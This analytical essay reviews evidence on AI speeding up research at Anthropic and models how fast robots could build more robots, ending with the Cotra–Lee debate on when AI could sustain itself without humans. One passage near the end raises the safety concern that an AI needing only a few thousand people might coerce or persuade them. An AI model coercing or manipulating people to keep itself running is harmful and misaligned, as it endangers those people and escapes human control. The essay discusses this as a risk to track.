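In the middle column, Anthropic has already gained nearly all it can from making its staff faster. Further acceleration would have to come from shortening the other 48%.

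However, the calculation may rely too heavily on the figure of 12, which comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treats it as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold gain is very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI but have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

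The Automation Index gives another reason for doubt. If people become 12 times as productive across all their old work, that work must take them a twelfth of the time it once did. Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads now took them no time, the other 74% would have to take about a ninth of its former time, although people direct most of that work closely. The index dates from August and covers the whole company, while the polls date from October and cover users of the best model, so the two could differ somewhat. But a gap this large suggests that staff are counting something other than productivity on their old work.

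Reported speed gains may include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is an enormous gain when measured by time saved, but Anthropic would not have paid someone to spend four years on those fixes, so they were worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's work. METR (2026) separates "speed" from "value" for this reason in its May survey of AI users. People who use AI for many extra low-priority tasks can report a large gain in speed while producing only a little more of what their team wants.

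People also misjudge how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR's first one, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the follow-up became unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. AI may help those developers most, so the follow-up probably understates the gain.

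The figures also cover different periods, since the 12 describes October 2026 and the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year, when staff were using weaker models. If the average gain over that year was fivefold, the staff's work must have made up 59% of the process to produce 1.9, and the ceiling in the middle column rises from 2.1 to about 2.5, which is still low.

### Have the predicted bottlenecks appeared?

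METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

The finding is compatible with a bottleneck that slows research without stopping it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Brinsa points out that an experiment someone sets up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. In that case, progress would continue and METR could truthfully report that nothing was preventing it, even if speeding up staff added less and less to it.

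The low ceiling also applies only while AI mainly assists people. METR was told that most of the acceleration still comes from such assistance, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If AI could also shorten the rest of the process, for example by learning as much from fewer or smaller training runs, the ceiling would rise, though chips would remain scarce.

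Figures from other companies are hard to compare with Anthropic's. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher has grown far less than researchers' use of AI. This pattern looks much more like a bottleneck. Naam reports that at Google, too, AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends predict, and that Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. OpenAI still says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

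In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and propose that companies also report what share of their research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. If experiments are the bottleneck, the share of the budget spent on experiments should rise as research labour gets cheaper. To show this, companies would have to report spending on chips that run experiments separately from spending on chips that run AI researchers, because both count as capital.

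## How fast robots could build more robots

The research loop can fade even when AI does all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The production loop doesn't have this weakness, because a factory that builds a copy of itself needs materials, energy and labour, but no new ideas. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software.

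### Why a fixed workforce holds growth down

Companies can manufacture machines but not workers. Suppose machines earn a third of all income and can partly stand in for workers (a σ of 1). Doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same then raises output by only 26%, since the cube root of two is about 1.26. The cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles, however, so more and more investment goes to maintaining the existing stock. Binder notes that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment.

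If robots can do workers' tasks, factories can produce labour by building robots. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, explains how this could affect growth. When an economy can expand every input by reinvesting its output, growth is exponential if doubling the inputs doubles the output, and the growth rate rises if output more than doubles. Even one input that the economy cannot produce, such as workers, can make a rising growth rate fall instead.

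In a simple case, an economy's only product is a machine that makes more machines. Each dollar of machinery yields a dollar of output a year, and 30 cents of that replaces materials and worn parts. If the owners reinvest the other 70 cents as it comes in, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. It doubles in 0.69/0.7 years, or about one year (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If they reinvest half of the 70 cents and consume the rest, the rate is 0.35 and doubling takes about two years.

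### First people as hands, then robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers.
2. AI-directed robots run factories, including the factories that make robots, with no human labour.
3. Very small machines build things at the scale of molecules (nanotechnology).

In the first stage, AI can do the thinking but not the physical work, so it still needs people as hands. Workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI tells them what to do next. AI would also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. Office workers whose old jobs had gone would move into manual work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold:

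| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker produces more | 2 | A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Firms are better run | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More people do manual work | 2 | Office workers change jobs |

The product is 12, rounded down to ten. The first factor assumes AI can raise the average worker to a level that about one worker in 700 reaches today.

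The second factor looks too high. The third part of Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines the same gap between good and average factories. It cites research in which management, research spending, computing and staff education explain only about a third of the spread in productivity between plants. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors. Binder therefore estimates that AI would raise the average factory's productivity by about 17%. Replacing 3 with 1.17 reduces the tenfold gain to a little under fivefold. The third factor also requires equipment for the new workers, because two welders sharing one torch can't do twice the work of one.

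The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that it would double in about a year at the start of the second stage.

One estimate starts from existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they held. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect skilled AI management to shorten this doubling time by a factor of two to four. Construction delays and labour costs would lengthen it, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would roughly offset both.

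The other estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and produces twice as much per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives less than six months for a $100,000 robot. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, and gets six weeks.

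However, a short payback time does not imply an equally short doubling time. A robot earns a worker's wage only while some machines lack operators. Once robots operate all of those machines, the next robot needs a new factory to work in. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by lengthening their five-month figure to between one and two years, then halve the result because nobody would have to pay human engineers and managers. They put less weight on this estimate than on the first.

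Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Across the economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots. If this pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so growth must hit a limit.

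Davidson and Hadshar estimate that limit from biology. They suggest that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, which seems right. Flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but robots would also have to build chip factories. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson accepted that the estimate could be too high or too low.

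### What every industry buys from every other

Binder starts from input-output tables, which record how many dollars of each product every industry buys to make a dollar of its own output, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Leontief, the economist who compared workers with horses, developed the method and used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Binder combines them with government figures on the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

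The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such a set of recipes allows. Suppose an economy has 20 machines and 10 tonnes of steel. In a year each machine makes two tonnes of steel and then wears out, while each tonne of steel becomes eight new machines. After a year there are 80 machines and 40 tonnes of steel, four times as much of both. If the economy had started with 25 machines and 5 tonnes, it would have ended the year with ten times as much steel but only 1.6 times as many machines. The best starting mix maximises the growth of whichever product grows slowest. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states this as a search for the largest number ρ such that the output of every good is at least ρ times its input.

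The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this with 398 of the 402 industries plus two new ones. The new industries supply robots and computing in place of workers. All other production methods stay as they were in 2017. The table gives the results for plants that run day and night with pauses for maintenance. Each row after the second changes one assumption in the second row.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
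|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000, computing at the central estimate | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| New buildings wait two years to enter use, equipment half a year | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |
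| Owners reinvest half of output | 0.40 | 21 months |

For comparison, an economy that grows at 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

Binder's August 2026 article gives similar figures, with a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested and "closer to two years than one" without fossil fuels. Binder also claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. This seems inconsistent with the table, where growth falls by about two fifths. Computing costs could also be off by more than a factor of ten, because Binder's estimate relies on a guess about how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that guess spans a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall quickly.

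Several of these problems would probably occur together. The economy doubles in 14 months if robots and computing cost what the central estimates suggest, mining and fuel cost twice the usual amount, and delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If plants also keep today's working hours, doubling takes 18 months. If people consume as much as a standard economic model of saving suggests, these doubling times rise to about two and three years. Growth would still be more than ten times as fast as today's.

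The fast-growing economy would be very different from today's, because it would mostly produce things used to make more output. Construction would rise from 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. The growth rate would therefore not depend on whether AI could replace doctors or babysitters.

The tables average across each industry, so they can hide a shortage of one specialised product, and more careful arithmetic can't fix that. A reader suggested in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that advanced chips might be such a product. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but acknowledged not having looked into it in detail.

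### Delays, and factories with no people in them

The one-machine economy shows how delays work. If a machine takes d years to build and install, the machines that start work today come from the output of d years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g then has to satisfy

g = 0.7 × e^(−g × d)

With no delay, the economy doubles in one year. With a six-month delay, it doubles in 1.3 years, and with a two-year delay, it doubles in 2.0 years. A delay also reduces the benefit of better machines. If the surplus from each dollar of machinery rises from 70 cents to $1.40, the doubling time falls from one year to six months without a delay, but only from 2.0 years to 1.4 with a two-year delay.

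Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Materials wait an average of about half the construction time before the factory opens, because builders install the last of them just before opening. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could put up most structures in three to six months, though governments would have to issue permits just as quickly.

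If delays are short, changing how factories work could speed up growth further. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes whatever industry buys only because it employs people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. It also replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will be a negligible part of the total stock for most of its life, so paying extra for durability makes little sense.

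Old methods could become useful again. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one, but less machinery per tonne of steel. If robot labour is cheap and machinery is scarce, the old design is better. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months, without any new technology beyond the AI and robots. Removing the offices is the safest part of this estimate. Much of the rest depends on guesses about how lightly engineers could build equipment.

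### Getting there from today's economy

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. The United States mostly makes consumer goods and services, and it has very few robots that could replace a worker. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to turn the US economy into the first kind while people keep consuming as much as they do today. It uses energy production as its measure, because everything else needs energy and power plants are slow to expand.

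| Energy production reaches | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that new plants start work at once. With a half-year delay and half of output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if plants run day and night, and the second takes another 2.3. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most are homes or already make things people need.

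Robots would not be the slowest part. Their number would pass 20 million in about four years and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth year. As a check, Binder cites a separate Epoch AI study of humanoid robot parts, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that outside investors would invest heavily in such profitable machines. Early growth would then depend on how many robots the factories could make rather than on what the first robots earned.

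The speed of the build-up depends surprisingly little on how much people invest at the start. In a simplified version of Binder's model, output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into the automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Exponential growth makes up for a small start, so a country where most investors hesitated would be only several years behind.

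These times assume a planner who knows every industry's needs and directs investment accordingly from the first day. Real investors would have to discover which machines were scarce, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked, so the build-up could take longer. It could also go faster if industry had already shifted towards automation by the time robots could do everything. Binder thinks that more people might work in factories during the boom. People could therefore be in greater demand in the first few years of the build-up than they are now.

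### Copper, oil and sunlight

The most common objection to growth on this scale is that raw materials would limit it. Binder answers that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on the total. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much equipment per tonne, growth would slow only from 0.79 a year to 0.78.

Copper is the metal of most concern because its ore is getting poorer. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would mine 0.15% ore and need roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch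 to aluminium for most electrical uses. Aluminium ore is plentiful, and an aluminium wire is thicker than a copper wire that carries the same current but weighs half as much.

Oil is a harder limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second copy of today's factories, roads and buildings would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and an economy five times the present size would need more oil than remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would therefore have to run on electricity, which explains the slower growth in the nuclear and solar rows of the table. The solar figure is too favourable because it assumes four hours of battery storage, and Binder agrees with a reader that this is not nearly enough.

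Solar panels also take time to generate as much energy as it took to make them. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note cites studies that put this payback time at one to four years and concludes that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. The objection holds for current panels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that an economy's growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time of its energy supply. Binder puts the payback time of today's large solar farms at 1.6 years, so an economy powered by them could not double in less than about 13 months.

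Today's solar panels, however, are built to last for decades. Binder designs a thin plastic solar film that robots would roll out on the ground and replace after a year. The system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. It could double in about 16 days, counting the factories that make it and supply-chain delays. Epoch AI knows of no other public analysis that describes a future technology for an AI workforce in this much detail. But the design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The result also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips may well multiply more slowly.

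New mines are slow to open as well as expensive. Another reader of the note points out that a mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a finished feasibility study, then nearly two years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow sixfold during construction alone, so the builders would have to plan for customers who did not exist yet. Robots could dig faster and governments could speed up permits, but nobody in this debate has worked out by how much.

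Davidson replies that shortages have never stopped economic growth before, because high prices lead people to find new deposits and substitutes. A third reader points out that this record covers growth in output by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 since the Industrial Revolution. A materials shortage would therefore be surprising during the next tenfold increase, but much less so during the next thousandfold increase. That is a fair reading of the history, and even a tenfold increase would be more than three doublings.

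### Who would want all those machines

One of Binder's readers asks who would buy a car every other day. Demand would not limit the first few doublings, because Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would continue only if the machines' owners wanted something other than consumer goods. Another reader suggests an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder expects rival countries to keep reinvesting for fear of falling behind.

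How much the owners reinvest matters as much as any property of the robots. Davidson notes that people consume about 80% of output today. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long as he and Hadshar estimate, or about five years instead of one.

The forecasts therefore describe what a fully automated economy could do if its owners chose growth. In an introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo similarly thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder regards economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, and grants that they may be right. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when machines eventually do every task, so the disagreement is largely about whether and when that will happen.

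### Can AI that does office work also run a factory?

Binder's estimate depends on the argument that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. This seems plausible because operating a machine from a distance, as some surgeons already do, is a remote job.

But this makes "every remote job" a hard condition to meet. AI that writes excellent software and proves theorems may still be unable to guide a robot arm through a repair. Davidson and Hadshar expect such physical skills to come later, partly because data on physical work is expensive to collect. Binder thinks current AI systems are not close to meeting the condition. If physical skills lag for years, the economy stays in the first stage, with AI giving the instructions and people doing the physical work.

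Remote control also shows only that a machine can do a job, not that it can do it cheaply. Companies have mostly used it where people could not go. But slowness alone would not matter much, because a robot that works around the clock at a third of human speed does about as much in a year as one and a half people. Even if robots and computing got only a tenth as much done for their cost, the economy would still double in about 18 months, as in the third row of the table.

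A task that robots can't do at all would make the number of workers limit growth again, as in Binder's case of one task in twenty. Fine handwork and repairing broken machines are obvious candidates.

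## Hands, repairs, chip factories and unwritten know-how as physical limits

Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about how long production will need people for work such as fine assembly and repairs. Their 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, is about self-sufficient AI, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every person on Earth died.

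According to Cotra, who proposed this milestone in January 2026, it would require robots to maintain the power plants and data centres. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations for the chips. As the best materials ran out, the AI would have to invent substitutes.

Being able to do the work would not be enough if people were still doing it. AI that could run the power grid, for example, might lose power before it could build robots to take over. Cotra doesn't see this as a flaw in the definition, because she expects the AI industry to hand over the work within a couple of years of AI being able to do it.

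She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

### Where the two forecasts part

Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He and Cotra disagree mainly about robots' bodies. Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and Cotra suspects they are not very useful mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly. Lee thinks the robots' hands are not good enough and that the robots break down too soon.

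Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments doubled every year from there, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, close to the lower end of Lee's range. If they tripled every year, it would pass that mark in 2033. Subtracting the 10 to 20 years from Lee's median of 50 leaves a wait of 30 to 40 years for the prototype, or for robots that can do the last few tasks.

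Lee bases his caution partly on Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches on university campuses. He saw them six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots have not spread that far, although they needed no technical breakthrough. This is fairly weak evidence about humanoids. Lee thinks thin profit margins partly explain the robots' slow spread, whereas a robot that replaced a factory worker might pay for itself within months. Self-driving cars, which Jones also cites as slow to arrive despite a large reward, are better evidence for Lee's caution. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

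Cotra's forecast also includes a route that bypasses today's kind of robot. Very capable AI might direct laboratory work leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find something like this, but that it could take decades. Neither offers much evidence on this point.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues in detail that today's humanoid robots will never be good with their hands. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

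AI has learned to handle speech, images and text from huge amounts of data. Brooks points out that people already had good ways of recording all three, because they had long wanted to hear, see and read things from far away. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. Tesla and Figure, which both build humanoids, train them largely on videos of people at work. The videos leave out the forces and vibrations the workers feel.

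Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden that shows how much people rely on touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares human hands with some existing robot hands:

| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensors | about 17,000 | 17 in one model, 94 in another |
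| Weight it can lift | about 20 kg for an average man | 4 kg and 9 kg in two advanced models |

Each human fingertip has about 1,000 touch sensors. Brooks adds that nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Most factory robots use two-fingered grippers or suction cups.

Binder argues that the limit on robots' manual work is control rather than hardware. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a cable-operated split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than these hooks, so a capable enough AI should be able to do similar work with them. Robots also don't need tools that fit a hand, since an engineer can mount the tool directly on a robot's arm.

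These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Brooks is criticising the plan to put humanoids into existing jobs without changing the jobs. When a reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job, Brooks replied that her dexterity is far from what factory work requires. He added that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs, which is what Binder proposes.

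The match experiment also supports both sides. The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, and a robot can make up for slowness by working around the clock. Brooks thinks robots trained by current methods won't learn the tasks at all, so he says speed is not his point. Better training data might solve that problem. He describes an MIT device in which a person's fingers steer a robot hand fitted with touch sensors, so the system can record movement and touch together.

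Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Poor hands therefore look more like an added cost than a permanent limit, at least in new factories. Poor hands matter more for existing equipment and delicate repairs.

Better robot hands will take physical research. ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on electronic skins and artificial muscles. Inference Magazine expects AI to help by suggesting materials and sensor layouts, but notes that simulation can't fully replace a month of heavy use. A reader objects, much as Binder does, that very capable AI could steer the robots we already have, but those robots would wear out just as fast.

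### A robot that breaks every week

Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries.

Suppose robots are the only equipment an economy needs, and that their number would double in a year if they never broke. That is a continuous growth rate of 69% a year. If each robot breaks once a week and each repair costs 1% of the price of a new robot, repairs use up the equivalent of 52% of the stock every year. Growth falls to 17%, and doubling takes four years. If a repair costs more than about 1.3% of the price of a new robot, the number of robots shrinks.

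This case is harsh because an automated economy would also need buildings, machine tools and power plants, which don't break every week. The last column of the table assumes that robots make up only a tenth of the value of all equipment.

| Cost of one repair, as a share of a new robot's price | Doubling time if robots are all the equipment | Doubling time if robots are a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
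| 0.5% | 19 months | 12 months |
| 1% | 4 years | 13 months |
| 2% | none, the stock shrinks | 14 months |
| 5% | none, the stock shrinks | 19 months |
| 10% | none, the stock shrinks | 4 years |

For a $30,000 robot, 1% is $300, which might pay for a new motor. Sending the robot back to the factory could cost ten times as much, and the doubling time would then be four years even in the last column. The robot also does no work during repairs, so if two days of repairs follow every seven days of work, the owner needs nine robots to do the work of seven.

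The table assumes that robots can do the repairs. If only people can, the number of technicians limits the number of robots. If each robot breaks once a week and each repair takes an hour, a technician who works 40 hours a week can look after 40 robots, so 100 million robots need 2.5 million technicians. If robots broke only once a year, about 48,000 technicians would be enough.

Companies can avoid much of this cost by using simpler machines, though they still need a person in the factory. Lee observes that a specialised robot is usually cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid, and that it can often do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts next to it.

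### The last 1%, scattered over the world

Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. Much of the remaining work would be in awkward places. People would still have to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and do whatever the machines can't do at a mine in Chile.

Distance weakens Binder's argument that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, because nobody can be at two sites at once. Suppose the machines depend on a million separate sites, and each needs a person 1% of the time, at unpredictable moments. The work itself would occupy only 42,000 people working 40 hours a week. But if every site needs someone present at all hours, staffing them would take 4.2 million people.

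Whether people have to be on site depends on what the robots lack. If they lack judgement, people can take over remotely from anywhere in the world, and the 42,000 could all work in one building. If their hands aren't good enough, someone has to go to the site. Lee's argument about geography therefore depends on his argument about robots' bodies.

Self-sufficient AI would also not need all of today's industries. For example, it would not need cables run to homes if no people were left to live in them. But *Asterisk*'s interviewer, Clara Collier, doubts that anyone can neatly separate the industries that support AI from the rest. Chips and power plants depend on thousands of components from upstream suppliers, and automating each of those suppliers may bring little profit.

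Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because companies trained them on a broad range of text, and she thinks physical tasks will follow a similar pattern. The comparison is reasonable for the AI that controls the robots but weaker for their bodies. A language model can use the same chips for every subject, while work in a crawl space and work in a mine may require robots of very different sizes and strengths.

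### What chip engineers know but have not written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things that aren't in any textbook, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the specialists' work is profitable. Cotra also suggests that AI may become so good at learning that it can use textbooks and experiments to work out the missing knowledge, even if it does the job badly at first.

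Lee isn't sure the profits would be large. Machines probably do most of the routine work in chip factories already, and people are there to fix the machines when something goes wrong. Replacing those people would save their salaries, but the factory might not run much faster.

Cotra answers that most of the gain would come from building more factories. She expects AI companies to want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Collier adds that efforts to bring chip production to the United States have run short of trained people. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, and suggests the main obstacle may be that the Taiwanese experts' knowledge is hard to pass on. If he is right about that, Cotra's first reply becomes stronger, because anyone who taught this knowledge to an AI could use it in every new factory.

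AI might still miss the rarest problems. If a fault occurs once every ten years in a typical factory, a year of recordings from one factory has only about a 10% chance of including it. Recording 20 similar factories for a year would raise the chance to 86%, but competing manufacturers would have to share their data.

Cotra's second reply depends on how quickly the AI can learn from its mistakes. Suppose a batch of chips takes three months to make, and a wrong setting shows up only in the finished chips. Correcting 20 faults one after another would take five years, and the AI's existing chips would have to last that long. The AI could save time by testing many settings at once or by catching faults earlier with better measurements. Intelligence would help with both, but each batch would still take three months.

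Lee's scenario is also harsher than what is likely, because all the experts vanish before any AI has learned from them. AI will probably work alongside human experts for years first. Unwritten know-how therefore looks more likely to delay self-sufficient AI than to prevent it.

### Thousands of human hands, or tens of millions

Cotra also asks Lee about an easier milestone, in which AI might survive by directing a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. This is much like the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

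Lee thinks AI could run a society in this way at least a decade before robots could cost-effectively do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to cooperate. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. If a thousand were enough, he says, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

Cotra explains that she means a few thousand people alongside millions of robots, doing odd jobs as people do in today's most automated factories. Lee still disagrees because there are so many scattered tasks, although he is unsure whether they would require millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

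The examples above show why the estimates can differ so much. If robots break once a year instead of once a week, the number of technicians needed falls about fiftyfold. If people can handle problems by remote control instead of waiting at every site, it falls a hundredfold. Cotra's estimate of a few thousand would require robots that are both reliable and easy to control from a distance, or an AI population that needs far fewer machines than in these examples.

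Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how that number changes. The number matters for safety because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or persuade enough of them. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because it will be unclear how replaceable the last few workers are.

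### How far machines build machines today

Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The number is rising rapidly, with Counterpoint Research counting more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the firm's third-quarter figure as more than 16,000.

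But few of these robots do factory work. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, and about 19% to services such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. By comparison, the world's factories have 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). IT之家 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from places like theme parks and shops, and that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

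WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another research firm, which counted only 19,100 shipments in the same six months but classed more than 70% of them as industrial or commercial. The two breakdowns may be compatible, since greeting visitors at a theme park is also a commercial use. IDC (2026), a market research company, reported in April that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

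Humanoid robots in factories are also still slow. The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH said in January 2026 that its latest industrial model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Working longer hours could make up for that, but only on tasks the robot can do, and only if it rarely breaks.

In September, UBTECH opened a factory in the Chinese city of Liuzhou where humanoid robots help build other humanoids. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the robots unstack, load and carry goods alongside human staff. The line can finish a robot every ten minutes, and the planned output is more than 10,000 a year. Making 10,000 at that speed would take about 1,670 hours, less than a year of single full-time shifts, so the target doesn't require a factory that runs day and night without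 people.

MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), an article on a Latvian news site, notes that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own. The article also describes a trial at a BMW plant in the United States, where a humanoid robot made by Figure helped build more than 30,000 cars in ten months by picking up metal parts and placing them for welding.

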